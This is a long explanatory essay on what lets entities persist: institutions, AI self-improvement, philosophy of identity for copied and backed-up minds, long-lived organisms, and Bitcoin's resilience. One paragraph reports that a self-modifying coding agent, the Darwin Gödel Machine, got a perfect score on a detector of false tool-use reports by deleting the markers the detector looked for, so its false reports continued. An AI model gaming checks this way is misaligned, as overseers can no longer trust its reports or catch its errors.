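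Forethought considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether, though Forethought notes that this might prevent it from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Forethought's case for survival over millions of years also assumes that the institution faces no rival of similar strength, so it can survive without adapting. An entity with strong opponents has to keep adapting because its opponents do, as the Red Queen hypothesis describes.

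### What AI self-improvement has shown

By October 2026, according to Moser and colleagues, AI systems were writing code, revising their own prompts and proposing changes to their own components. An earlier example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025. It uses the company's Gemini models to write candidate programs and automatic tests to select the best. One of these programs sped up a calculation used to train Gemini and cut the total training time by about 1 per cent, so an AI system helped to improve the process that produces its own successors.

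Also in 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions and can build on any of them, so it combines Eubanks's two strategies. Over 80 rounds of changes, its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without the ability to improve how the agent makes changes, did worse. The agent improved only how it used its underlying language model, which stayed the same throughout.

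Both systems improved at tasks that people had chosen and could score automatically. Resistance to attack is harder to score, because a new attacker may try something no test covers. A change that raises a programming score could also make the system easier to destroy.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also showed how self-modification can defeat a test. Its underlying model sometimes produced false reports of having run software tools, and the researchers asked the agent to fix this. Their program detected false reports by looking for markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the false reports continued undetected.

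## Whether the survivor is the same entity

An entity that keeps rewriting itself may eventually contain nothing it started with, even if every change was safe. Whether the original has then survived depends on what makes a later thing the same entity as an earlier one. Copying raises the same question because it produces several entities with an equal claim to be the original. So does restoring a backup, which leaves a gap in the entity's existence and loses everything it learned after the backup.

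An entity's expected lifetime can depend heavily on whether a surviving copy counts as the same entity. By the earlier calculation, a group of ten copies, each with a 5 per cent yearly chance of failing, lasts about 10 trillion years if the owner replaces failures every year. A mind that survives as long as any copy does lasts that long too. But if each copy is a separate mind that dies with its machine, each lasts 20 years on average, and the other copies don't extend its life.

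The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns against confusing whether someone still exists, which is the question here, with whether she has changed. People who say that an illness made someone "a different person" mean that she changed, and assume that she still exists.

### The same body

On one view, a person lasts as long as a particular body or living organism does. The philosopher Bernard Williams supported this view in the 1950s with the case of a man who loses his own memories and acquires accurate memories of the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If this change made the man Fawkes, it could make his brother Fawkes at the same time. But they can't both be Fawkes, and neither has a better claim. Williams concluded that neither brother is Fawkes, even though both have memories of his life.

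Another argument for biological views starts from the human animal sitting in your chair. It has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If you are something other than this animal, two thinkers are having each of your thoughts. Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, reports the reply that biological views have many of the same difficulties. For example, the animal's brain seems to think too.

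Bodies can also divide. When someone cuts a planarian in half and both halves regrow, both new worms are continuous with the old one. Sider, in *All the World's a Stage*, points out that any relation that can branch this way, including bodily continuity, causes the same trouble. Williams's argument therefore also threatens his own view, unless he adds a rule about branching.

If identity depends on physical continuity, an entity can remain the same through a long pause. The nematodes from the Siberian permafrost were inactive for about 46,000 years, but their bodies existed throughout. A mind restored on new hardware lacks this continuity, so on this view a backup preserves only a record of the mind.

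### The same memories and character

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century believe that a person survives in whoever inherits her mental life. An imagined brain transplant shows why this view is appealing. Suppose surgeons are about to move your brain into a stranger's head, and the person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless you or the stranger pays in advance. If you are both entirely selfish, you seem to be the one with a reason to pay, because the person who wakes up will have your memories and believe he is you.

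Direct memory is too strict a test of whether the survivor is the same entity. In Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century example, an old general remembers his first campaign, during which he remembered a childhood beating, but he has since forgotten the beating. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, separates connectedness from continuity to handle such cases. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that someone later carries out, or a lasting trait of character. Continuity is an overlapping chain of sufficiently strong links. The general is continuous with the boy but has few connections to him.

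The difference between continuity and direct connection is large for a mind that improves itself. Suppose it replaces a random tenth of its memories and traits every year. It keeps 90 per cent of the original ones after one year, 35 per cent after ten and about half of one per cent after fifty. Continuity never breaks, because each year is strongly linked to the next, but after fifty years the mind has almost no direct connection to the original.

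Supporters of the psychological view disagree about whether psychological links must have their normal cause, the survival of the brain. A backup can preserve a mind only if another reliable cause is enough. Many supporters also hold that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch, since two separate people cannot both be the original. On that view, starting a second copy as a precaution would end the original, so a mind's survival could depend on whether someone elsewhere switched on a machine.

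### Parfit on what matters

Parfit accepts that a person who divides is identical to neither of the two people who result, but he denies that this is a loss. Suppose each half of someone's brain goes into a new body, and both people who wake up have the original's memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, the person who woke up with it would have been the original. The survival of the other half doesn't weaken that person's relation to the original. Parfit concludes that the original's relation to each of them is as good as survival, and that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which philosophers in this debate call the R-relation.

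According to Parfit, people who object that ceasing to exist can't be as good as surviving are assuming that identity is a further fact, beyond all the facts about brains and memories. If there is no such fact, nothing is missing. He is more sympathetic to the worry that two successors are too many. Being married twice may not be quite as good as being married once, he writes, but it would be absurd to say that it amounts to being single.

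Parfit also thinks that having a replica is as good as surviving, whether or not we call the replica the same person. An out-of-date backup is a harder case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes sleeping pills that erase all memory of the last half-hour before sleep. During that half-hour, the person has no future self whose mental life will continue from that point. Nobody regards taking such a pill as dying, so Parfit argues that dying shortly after a replica is made is about as good as ordinary survival. The comparison is less comforting when the backup is a year old, because much more is lost.

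Psychological connectedness comes in degrees, unlike identity. Parfit infers that a person may reasonably care less about her distant future if little of what she is now will survive into it. An immortal could then reasonably care a great deal about the next century and very little about a century a million years away.

### Lewis and Methuselah

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the philosopher David Lewis tried to show that identity and the R-relation both matter. He thought of a person as made of short-lived stages, as a train is made of cars. On his view, a person is a largest possible set of stages that are all R-related to one another. The set has to be the largest possible because nobody thinks that your Tuesday stages make up a person of their own, as *Lewis* (2001), a university handout on the paper, points out.

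Lewis holds that when someone divides, there were two people all along, who shared their stages until the division. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. He also objects that, before the division, each of the two is R-related to the other's later stages. If the R-relation is what matters, each has what matters in stages that belong to someone else, so identity can't be what matters.

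Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies with a case in which one of the two people dies soon after the division and the other lives for years. They can't want different things before the division, because one shared stage does the thinking for both. Their wish to survive must be either "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". He thinks the first is closer to what people ordinarily want. The one who lives for years clearly has what matters, even though the second wish fails.

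Lewis applies this to a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. From time to time somebody records your mind, and if you die in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. This satisfies the weaker wish of the person who decides to be recorded. But by the same reasoning, it does nothing for the person a day later, who no longer shares stages with anyone who will outlive the accident.

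Lewis also considered Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. New memories gradually crowd out his old ones. Lewis set an exact cutoff by supposing that stages more than 137 years apart are not R-related. Every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is then a person, and his stage at age 400 belongs to all the people who began when he was between 263 and 400. The person who began at his birth ends at 137, although the body lives for another 832 years.

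On Lewis's view, no amount of redundancy lets a changing mind survive once its later stages are no longer connected to its earlier ones. If two stages are R-related only when they share at least half of their memories and traits, the mind that replaces a tenth of itself each year would be a series of overlapping people, each lasting about six and a half years. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) describes the standard psychological view, which allows a future person to be you without any connectedness. Parfit likewise took the case to show that continuity can remain when connectedness has gone.

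### Schneider against immortality by upload

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in the Nautilus article *Could an AI Be Immortal?*, asks whether an AI could achieve "functional immortality" by uploading and downloading backups until the end of the universe. Her example is Data, an android in *Star Trek*, who uploads his brain to his ship's computer just before aliens dismantle him.

She argues that Data dies, and that people who think otherwise wrongly assume a mind is a program. A mind exists over time and acts on the world, while a program is abstract, like an equation, with no location and no power to cause events. The ship's computer would run another instance of Data's type of program, but that wouldn't save Data, just as the existence of other cars of the same model wouldn't save yours from a crusher.

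A defender of backups can accept that a mind is not an abstract program. The question is whether several instances of one program can belong to one mind. Lewis's persons, for example, consist of concrete stages, and Schneider's argument does not rule out that stages on two machines are parts of one person. Mike Perry, a supporter of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), goes further in *Deconstructing Deathism* (2013), suggesting that if survival depends only on a pattern, a person could continue as a duplicate in another universe.

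Schneider agrees that Data could survive for billions of years by avoiding accidents and replacing worn parts. This makes the line between repair and copying important. A new memory unit is useless to Data until someone copies the old unit's contents into it. Suppose he has a hundred units and replaces one a day. Replacing all hundred in a second would move the same information between the same units. Schneider could answer that a working android exists throughout the slow replacement, but she would have to explain why this matters so much.

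### Perry's growing archive

Perry's main concern is the slow loss that affects Methuselah. In his view, an immortal that cycled through a limited set of experiences forever would only be repeating a finite life. It has to keep gaining new experiences, and to preserve and keep recalling a growing record of them. But as the record grows, the first century becomes an ever smaller part of it, a problem he calls dilution.

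His solution is to reserve some time for reviewing the past and to give each century a fixed share of it, which never shrinks however long the immortal lives. In the simplest schedule, the first century gets half of this time, the second a quarter, and so on. A gentler schedule gives century n the share

c × [1/(n + c − 1) − 1/(n + c)].

The second fraction for each century cancels the first fraction for the next, so the shares add up to 1 for any positive c.

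| Century | Share if each gets half the one before | Share if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2nd | 25% | 7.6% |
| 10th | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 40th | about 1 in a trillion | 0.4% |
| 1,000th | about 1 in 10^301 | about 1 in 100,000 |

With c = 10, an immortal that devoted a tenth of its life to such reviews would spend about 15 days of every hundred years reviewing its fortieth century.

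Regular recall would give distant stages of a long life some direct links, which Lewis's Methuselah lacks. But remembering is only one kind of connection. Perry quotes the philosopher John Hick, who remembered some events in a diary he had written at fifteen but did not feel that its author was himself. Perry answers that he can identify with his own early childhood, and that a general sense of being a particular individual could last between recalls. He concedes that nobody knows whether the universe can store a record that grows without limit. An entity confined to one isolated group of galaxies could not store one, because it would have only limited matter.

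### What counts as one AI

Philosophers usually ask whether a particular person survives, but with an AI system it may be unclear which entity the question is about. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares this difficulty to deciding what counts as the individual in Pando, a grove of aspens whose trunks share one root system. When someone talks to a chatbot, the individual might be that conversation, every conversation running on the same model weights, or a family of models that the developer keeps updating under one name.

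The entity might also be the character. The same weights can support a polite assistant or a sneaky one, depending on training and instructions. Kulveit thinks that with enough data, developers could probably train a different model to reproduce an existing character fairly well. He compares this to the upbringing of a tulku, a Tibetan lama recognised in childhood as the reincarnation of an earlier one. In a story that Kulveit asked ChatGPT to write, an AI character encourages a user to save their conversations and train a freely available model on them. If a character can survive that way, enough transcripts are a backup of it, even after the developer has deleted the original weights.

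One reader replied to Kulveit's post with a debate between three positions. On the first, any change to the weights kills the AI. On the second, human brains change all the time, so small, gradual changes preserve the AI, but a sudden large one may kill it. On the third, two AIs are versions of one mind if they would grow into the same thing, so an update can make an AI more itself. Another reader pointed to systems whose parts use different models and leave notes for each other, which look more like an organisation than a person.

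Training complicates the question further. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes how developers could have two different models take turns writing and reward them as a single player. Courts may need an answer before philosophers agree on one. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, argues that the first question after an AI causes harm will be which AI did it, and that even today one agent often consists of several instances of several models. Kulveit advises checking whether a conclusion still holds under different ideas of what the individual is.

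### One mind, ten copies and an old backup

Suppose engineers back up a mind and immediately copy it onto nine more machines. The original and its nine copies run separately for a year. A disaster then destroys nine of the machines and wipes the tenth. The engineers load the year-old backup onto the tenth machine and gradually rewrite the mind over the next decade, until almost none of its old memories and aims remain.

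| Position | After the restoration | After the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Physical continuity | Nine minds have died. The tenth survives with its memories reset. | The tenth still survives, because its machine does. |
| Schneider | All ten have died, and the restored mind is a new instance. | The new instance may survive if the changes are gradual. |
| Psychological continuity without branching | The original ended when the engineers copied it. All ten copies have died, and the restored mind is new. | The restored mind survives if each change leaves enough in place. |
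| Parfit | For the mind at the time of the backup, this is as good as survival. Each copy's last year is lost. | Little of what mattered remains. |
| Lewis | Eleven people shared the life before the backup. Ten have died and one lives. | The survivor is a different person, at the end of a chain of overlapping people. |
| Perry | The mind survives, with a setback. | It survives only if it keeps its old records and goes on recalling them. |

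On the physical view, the original has a one in ten chance of surviving, because it survives only if it was running on the tenth machine. The verdict for Schneider is an inference, because her example involves moving a mind to a different computer, not reloading it onto its own. Lewis's eleventh person is the restored mind, which split from the other ten at the backup. The mind before the backup therefore gets its wish that at least one of them survive, but the copies that ran for the following year do not get theirs.

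If the mind is an AI model of the kind Kulveit discusses, its weights may not have changed during that year. In that case, restoring them loses nothing stored in the weights, though every conversation has ended. On the strictest position in the readers' debate, the model dies when the engineers first edit it. Its character could last until the engineers changed how it behaves, and could return later if someone had saved enough of its writing.

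## Living things that come closest

Biologists have described some individual animals, groves of trees grown from one seed, and worldwide lineages of bacteria as potentially immortal, although they face very different dangers.

### Animals that do not age

Hydra is a freshwater animal a few millimetres long, with a tube-shaped body and a ring of tentacles. Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues (2015), in *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra*, followed 2,256 of them in 12 groups at two laboratories, for a combined 3.9 million days, or about 10,700 years. The risk of death was very low and did not rise with age, and fertility did not systematically decline.

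Archer and Hosken report in *Evolution* that about one Hydra in 167 died each year in ten of the groups. At that rate, half would still be alive after about 116 years. A University of Waikato blog post quotes the original paper's estimate that 5 per cent would be alive after 494 to 3,376 years, depending on the group. The longer figure implies a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,100.

These lifetimes are extrapolations, because the experiment had run for only about eight years. Archer and Hosken think it unlikely that ageing begins later, since Hydra can reproduce at five to ten days old and two of the main theories predict that ageing starts soon after reproduction becomes possible. Some of the animals came from clones that were already more than 33 years old, and they died no faster than the others.

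The estimated risk leaves out most of the Hydra deaths because, as *Forever young* (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2015) explains, they were laboratory accidents. Some animals stuck to the lid of their dish and dried out, and others fell on the floor. The researchers calculated the death rate from the natural deaths, about five a year. They kept predators away, fed each animal three times a week and held the water at 18°C. In the wild, an adult may last only a few weeks. If the average is four weeks, the risk of death there is about 2,000 times higher than in the laboratory.

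Hydra avoids ageing by constantly replacing its cells, renewing all of them within about four weeks. Like a flatworm, it can also regrow from a fragment. *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra* puts the smallest such fragment at 0.2 millimetres across, with about 300 of the cells that form the animal's two body layers. But whether hydra ages depends on its species and conditions. *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis* confirms that one species ages in water at 10°C. Hydra also reproduces by budding off clones of itself, and *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra* shows that budding can pass on tumours. Of 63 animals descended from a strain with tumours, 26 developed them too.

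The jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* ages, but it can return to an earlier stage of its life, the polyp. Polyps live attached to a surface and bud off swimming jellyfish. *Transcriptome Characterization of Reverse Development in Turritopsis dohrnii (Hydrozoa, Cnidaria)* (Matsumoto, Piraino and Miglietta, 2019) describes how a damaged, starving or old jellyfish shrinks into a cyst, a cluster of poorly specialised cells, and then grows back into a polyp. Some of its cells change from one type to another during this process.

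Nobody knows how many times one *Turritopsis* can rejuvenate. *Rejuvenation in invertebrates and their relevance for ageing biology* reports no noticeable limit, and *Genome assembly and transcriptomic analyses of the repeatedly rejuvenating jellyfish Turritopsis dohrnii* cites as many as ten cycles in one that researchers repeatedly injured with needles, though a higher limit could still exist. There also seems to be no study of death rates on the scale of the Hydra experiment, so the nickname "immortal jellyfish" refers to the animal's ability to rejuvenate rather than to a measured lifespan.

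Both animals remain easy to kill because each has one small, soft body in one place. A Hydra can regrow from fragments, but not if a predator swallows them all. The jellyfish rebuilds itself from its own damaged body, so it has to survive the damage long enough to become a cyst. Clones of either animal may live on elsewhere after it dies, but they are separate animals.

### Clones rooted to one site

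Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, is a clone that grew from a single seed. It covers about 43 hectares and has about 47,000 stems. *Post-glacial biogeography of trembling aspen inferred from habitat models and genetic variance* estimates that the stems weigh 6,000 tonnes. An aspen stem lives for 110 years on average, so if the number of stems stayed constant, the grove would lose and replace about 430 every year.

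In *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth’s largest organisms, Pando*, Rozenn Pineau and colleagues estimated the age of the aspen clone Pando from its mutations. They compared DNA from 89 parts of the grove and discarded variants also found in aspens outside the grove, since Pando had probably inherited those. This left 3,942 apparent mutations, which they used to draw a family tree of the stems. They converted the tree's depth into an estimated age of 12,000 to 37,000 years, using a rate of 1.33 mutations a year per 10 billion letters of DNA.

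Pando's estimated age range is wide because the method often misses rare mutations. When the team sequenced 12 samples eight times each, a single run detected only about a fifth of the mutations found in the repeated runs. The study had therefore either missed about 80 per cent of the true mutations or included many false ones. An earlier version of the study gave a range of 16,000 to 80,000 years, according to Live Science's *Pando, the world's largest organism, may have been growing nonstop*.

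Even the narrower range may be wrong. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the mutation rate came from a different kind of tree, and if Pando mutates twice as fast as assumed, it is half as old. The reviewer also noted that neighbouring stems were hardly more alike than distant ones, which could mean that many of the apparent mutations were errors. In its assessment of the Pando study, eLife calls the evidence on age "incomplete". Sediment from a nearby lake contains aspen pollen throughout the period, but the pollen could have come from other aspens.

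Pando's roots can survive underground when a fire kills the stems above, and the extra light and nutrients then stimulate new growth. But the whole clone would fit inside a circle 740 metres across, so a severe drought would affect all of it. Its stems also have nearly the same genes, and so nearly the same weaknesses to disease. In recent decades, deer and cattle have eaten many of the young shoots, which prevents parts of the grove from replacing stems that die. Spreading to new sites by seed would produce descendants rather than copies of Pando. It may also get harder, because *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* (Ally, Ritland and Otto, 2010) found that male fertility declines in older aspen clones.

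The fungus *Armillaria* spreads through the soil from tree to tree by growing root-like cords. For *Clonal evolution and genome stability in a 2500-year-old fungal individual* (2018), Anderson, Bruhn and colleagues collected 248 samples in a Michigan forest and used genetic markers and compatibility tests to find out which came from the same individual. One individual covered about 75 hectares. They estimated from its growth rate that it was at least 2,500 years old, and they put its mass at about 400 tonnes. When it was discovered in the late 1980s, the estimates were 1,500 years and 100 tonnes.

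A related fungus in Oregon is larger still. *Coarse-scale population structure of pathogenic Armillaria species in a mixed-conifer forest* (Ferguson, Dreisbach and colleagues, 2003) measured it at 965 hectares and up to 3,810 metres across. If it grew outwards from the middle, its edge has travelled about 1,900 metres. That would take 1,900 years at one metre a year or about 8,650 years at 22 centimetres a year, which are the two ends of the published range. But size can be a poor guide to age. *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species* used mutations to date a clone of eelgrass, a flowering plant that lives in the sea, at 352 years, although it was only about 20 metres across.

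The great age of a few clones does not show that clones in general are hard to kill. Suppose that 1,000 fungi start growing at the same time, and each has a 0.3 per cent chance of dying in any year. They live for 333 years on average, but the last one dies after about 2,500. Biologists who look for the biggest or oldest clone will find one of the lucky ones. The eelgrass study gives a better idea of the normal range, because it dated 15 clones from around the world. Most were less than 40 years old, and the oldest was 1,403.

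The Oregon fungus could survive many local fires, since much of it is underground and parts of it are kilometres apart. But all of it depends on one forest. If people cleared the land or the climate became too dry for trees, the fungus would eventually run out of wood.

### A cancer that has outlived its first host

The canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cancer that spreads between dogs when living tumour cells pass from one to another during mating and grow in the new host. All these tumours descend from the cells of one dog. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* dates that dog to about 11,000 years ago, while the more recent *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* gives 4,000 to 8,500 years. The dog is long dead by any ordinary standard, and only a line of its cells has survived.

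Each tumour is short-lived, usually shrinking after three to nine months. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* explains that the cancer rarely kills a dog unless the dog is a puppy or has a weak immune system. If each dog passed the cancer on after nine months, a lineage 6,000 years old would have gone through 8,000 dogs. The cancer's mildness probably helps it last, because a host that stays healthy can mate again and the host population does not collapse.

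The lineage now lives in at least 90 countries, according to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*. For most of its history, it lacked the protection of such a wide range. *The changing global distribution and prevalence of canine transmissible venereal tumour* reports that its worldwide populations separated only within the last few hundred years, though the mitochondrial study traces its travels with dogs over two thousand years.

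The cancer has also taken mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, from its hosts. Mitochondria have their own DNA. The mitochondrial study sequenced this DNA from 449 tumours and concluded that the lineage had acquired new mitochondria from dogs at least five times. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that this happened because a line of cells that reproduces only by copying itself accumulates harmful mutations, and mitochondria from a healthy dog could replace the damaged ones.

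There is less sign that the tumour is still adapting. At a meeting described in *Fifth International Biannual Evolution and Ecology of Cancer Conference*, Adrian Baez-Ortega presented evidence of neutral drift, meaning random genetic changes that neither help nor harm. People also know how to kill the tumour. *Canine Transmissible Venereal Tumor* reports that most cases respond to a single drug, vincristine, and that Western European countries with strict control of dog populations have almost no locally acquired cases. Elsewhere the cancer survives mainly because nobody has reached all the free-roaming dogs that carry it.

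### Bacteria, and what could sterilise the Earth

Bacteria have all four properties on a much larger scale. In 2019, Hans-Curt Flemming and Stefan Wuertz estimated that the Earth has about 10^30 bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms similar to bacteria. Both live in soil, in the sea, inside animals and in rock more than two kilometres underground. Under the right conditions, one cell can usually start a new population.

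Some species also form spores, which have a tough coat and almost no chemical activity. Many spores survive boiling and drying, and they can last for decades without food. Like the nematodes from the permafrost, they revive on their own when conditions are suitable. Claims that researchers have revived bacteria after 250 million years in salt crystals are controversial, because modern bacteria could have contaminated the samples.

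Bacteria adapt quickly because there are so many of them. The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes about two lasting errors for every 10 billion letters of DNA it copies. About ten millilitres of rich broth can hold 10 billion cells. At that error rate, they produce about two new mutants at any given letter each time they all divide. Many bacteria can also take up genes from other species, so a defence that evolved in one can spread to another.

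Bacteria as a group have survived for about 3.5 billion years, if the oldest widely accepted fossils are what they seem. That doesn't make a particular bacterium hard to kill. Whole strains can die out, and Archer and Hosken list bacteria among the organisms that age.

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, calculated what it would take to kill every living thing on Earth. They chose tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals, as the hardiest test case and assumed that the last ones would die only when the oceans boiled. Radiation is a smaller threat in deep water, which absorbs so much of it that the oceans would boil before a fatal dose reached the bottom.

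The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10^21 kilograms of water, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes 4,184 joules. To warm them by 100 degrees therefore takes

1.35 × 10^21 × 4,184 × 100 ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 joules.

Sloan and colleagues then worked out which events could deliver that much energy, and added the chance that a passing star would pull the Earth out of its orbit:

| Event | What it would take | Estimated chance per billion years |
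|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | A mass above 1.7 × 10^18 kilograms | At most about 1 in 100,000 |
| Supernova (exploding star) | A distance below 0.13 light years | Practically none, as no star is that close |
| Gamma-ray burst (a narrow jet of radiation) | A distance below 45 light years, with the jet pointing at Earth | About 1 in 3 billion |
| Passing star | An approach close enough to disrupt the Earth's orbit | About 1 in 30 million |

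The asteroid would need more than a thousand times the mass of the one that struck Chicxulub, and only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are large enough. A supernova at the distance of the nearest star would warm the oceans by only about 0.1°C. The paper also gives a total risk of less than 1 in 10 million per billion years, but the risk from asteroids alone may be a hundred times higher, so the asteroid figure is safer to use.

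Boiling the oceans is a better test of survival for microbes than for tardigrades. The tardigrades that survive 150°C are dried out and last only minutes, while some active ones die within a day at about 40°C. Some microbes can grow in water above 100°C under pressure, and those deep in rock might outlive the oceans for a time. An event too small to boil the oceans directly could still evaporate them if it set off a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour traps heat and evaporates more water. Sloan and colleagues estimate that this would take about a hundredth of the energy, though they still consider sterilisation very unlikely.

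The Sun is a much greater danger in the long run. It is slowly getting brighter and will probably cause Earth to lose its oceans within one or two billion years. Every lineage on the planet shares this risk, which will rise steeply as that time approaches. Bacteria could escape only by reaching another world.

### Lineages and individuals compared

| Case | Semi-autonomous parts | Distance | Backup | Adaptation | What could still end it |
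|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hydra | Small pieces can regrow the animal | None | None outside its body | Very little | A predator or a dry pond |
| One *Turritopsis* jellyfish | Cells can reorganise into a polyp | None | Its own body, as a cyst | Changes form, not genes | A predator, or damage too sudden for a cyst to form |
| Pando | About 47,000 stems | Under one or two kilometres | Roots that can resprout | Slow | Drought, disease or the loss of young shoots |
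| Oregon *Armillaria* | Cords and infected roots | Up to 3.8 kilometres | No known copy elsewhere | Probably slow | Loss of the forest |
| Canine tumour | Separate tumours in many dogs | At least 90 countries | No known dormant form | Mostly drift, plus new mitochondria | Treatment and control of dogs everywhere |
| Bacteria as a group | Nearly every cell | Worldwide, including deep rock | Spores and other dormant cells | Fast, with gene exchange | The brightening Sun or an enormous impact |

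Bacteria are the hardest to destroy, but the table only partly supports the idea that lineages that change outlast individuals that stay the same. If its age estimate is right, Pando is older than the canine tumour, although it has never left its site. The tumour is better protected against future disasters because it would survive the death of every infected dog in one country.

It is also unclear how much change contributed to these long lives. The Michigan fungus has an extremely low mutation rate, and the tumour seems to be changing by genetic drift. *Mosaic fungal individuals have the potential to evolve within a single generation* argues that long-lived *Armillaria* individuals contain varied cells and could adapt without reproducing, but it doesn't show that such adaptation helped them survive. Bacteria do change quickly, but they are numerous, widespread and often dormant too, so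 we can't tell from their record which property matters most. The experiment in which self-fertilising worms died out when the bacteria infecting them could evolve is better evidence that change is necessary against an opponent that adapts.

The comparison also favours lineages, because any surviving descendant counts, however changed. Even so, most lineages die out. Biologists commonly estimate that more than 99 per cent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, though nearly all could reproduce and evolve.

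Like lineages, the long-lived individuals in the table last by replacing their parts. At the laboratory death rate, a Hydra would live for 167 years on average and replace its cells about 2,000 times. If Pando is 12,000 years old, it has gone through at least a hundred generations of stems. The tumour replaces its parts by moving to new dogs, but Hydra and Pando keep all their replacements together, where one predator or one drought can reach them.

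## Computer networks that have outlived attempts to stop them

A computer network lasts only if people keep replacing its machines and repairing its software, unlike a Hydra, which replaces its own cells. The digital currency Bitcoin, file-sharing networks and some botnets (groups of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge) have survived accidents, bans or police action, or returned after them.

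### What a Bitcoin node stores

Bitcoin has run since January 2009 without a central server. Its record of payments, the blockchain, is a series of blocks, each containing a batch of transactions. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computation, and about every ten minutes one of them succeeds and adds a block. The winner collects new bitcoins and the transaction fees.

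A full Bitcoin node downloads every block since 2009 and checks it against the rules. Many full nodes keep the whole chain, which takes up several hundred gigabytes, and anyone could rebuild the record from any one of them. Others delete old blocks after checking them and keep a list of unspent coins, which is enough to check new payments but not to reconstruct the history. Nodes don't need the secret keys that owners use to spend their coins, so an owner who loses the only copy of a key loses the coins even if the network survives.

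Each Bitcoin node usually has between 8 and 125 connections, and when some are lost, it gets the addresses of other nodes from those that remain. If damage split the network in two, miners on both sides would keep adding blocks. After reconnection, every node would adopt the valid chain that took more computation, and payments recorded only in the other chain would no longer count. Because nodes compare computation instead of counting votes as the Byzantine generals do, nobody can gain control by running thousands of fake nodes.

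### China's mining ban

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep blocks ten minutes apart. If a fraction f of the computing power disappears just after an adjustment, the next one comes after 14/(1 − f) days:

| Computing power lost | Average time between blocks | Time to the next adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 18 minutes | 25 days |
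| 70% | 33 minutes | 47 days |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 140 days |
| 99% | 17 hours | 3.8 years |

Each adjustment can make Bitcoin's mining puzzle at most four times easier, so if the network lost 99 per cent of its computing power, it would take about five years to return to its normal pace of producing blocks.

China's ban on mining in June 2021 tested this mechanism. China's share of Bitcoin's computing power had peaked at about 44 per cent that year, according to *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the network's total power fell to 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) a second on 27 June. By 21 December it was back to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

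The lowest figure may exaggerate the fall, because single-day estimates depend on how many blocks miners happen to find. The network kept running throughout, but more slowly. On 3 July the software made the puzzle about 28 per cent easier, which implies that blocks had been arriving every 14 minutes on average.

The adjustment also gave miners a reason to return, because each working machine earned about 39 per cent more bitcoins for the same electricity. Many Chinese miners owned specialised machines that had little other use, so they moved them abroad.

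Other miners stayed in China and hid. The country's reported share of mining power fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 per cent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built that much hidden capacity in a month, and thinks many had probably kept working while disguising their locations. China still had 12 per cent of the world's mining power in 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026).

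Miners have less reason to continue when the price of bitcoin falls. Bitcoinist reports that total computing power fell from 1,083 exahashes a second in October 2025 to 953 in 2026, which it attributes to a lower price and to mining companies switching to AI data centres. The number of new bitcoins in each block also halves about every four years, so fees or a higher price will eventually have to pay for most of the mining.

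### How people repaired Bitcoin

On 15 August 2010, someone created about 184 billion bitcoins in a single transaction, although the rules allow only 21 million ever to exist. Nodes were supposed to reject any transaction that paid out more than it took in. But the total paid out was too large for the space the program had set aside for it, so it wrapped round to a number near zero, like a car's odometer passing its maximum, and the transaction passed the check.

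Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* records that a corrected program was available within five hours. Miners who installed it started a new chain without the false coins, which overtook the old chain 53 blocks after the faulty block. Nodes without the correction then switched to the new chain too, because it also followed their rules.

The second fault, on 11 March 2013, split the network between two versions of the software. Older versions used a database that limited how many records it could lock at once. A miner using the new version, 0.8, produced a block that needed more locks than many older nodes allowed. Andresen (2013) explains in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* that this limit had accidentally become a rule about which blocks were valid. About 60 per cent of the mining power was on the new version's chain, so the split would not resolve by itself.

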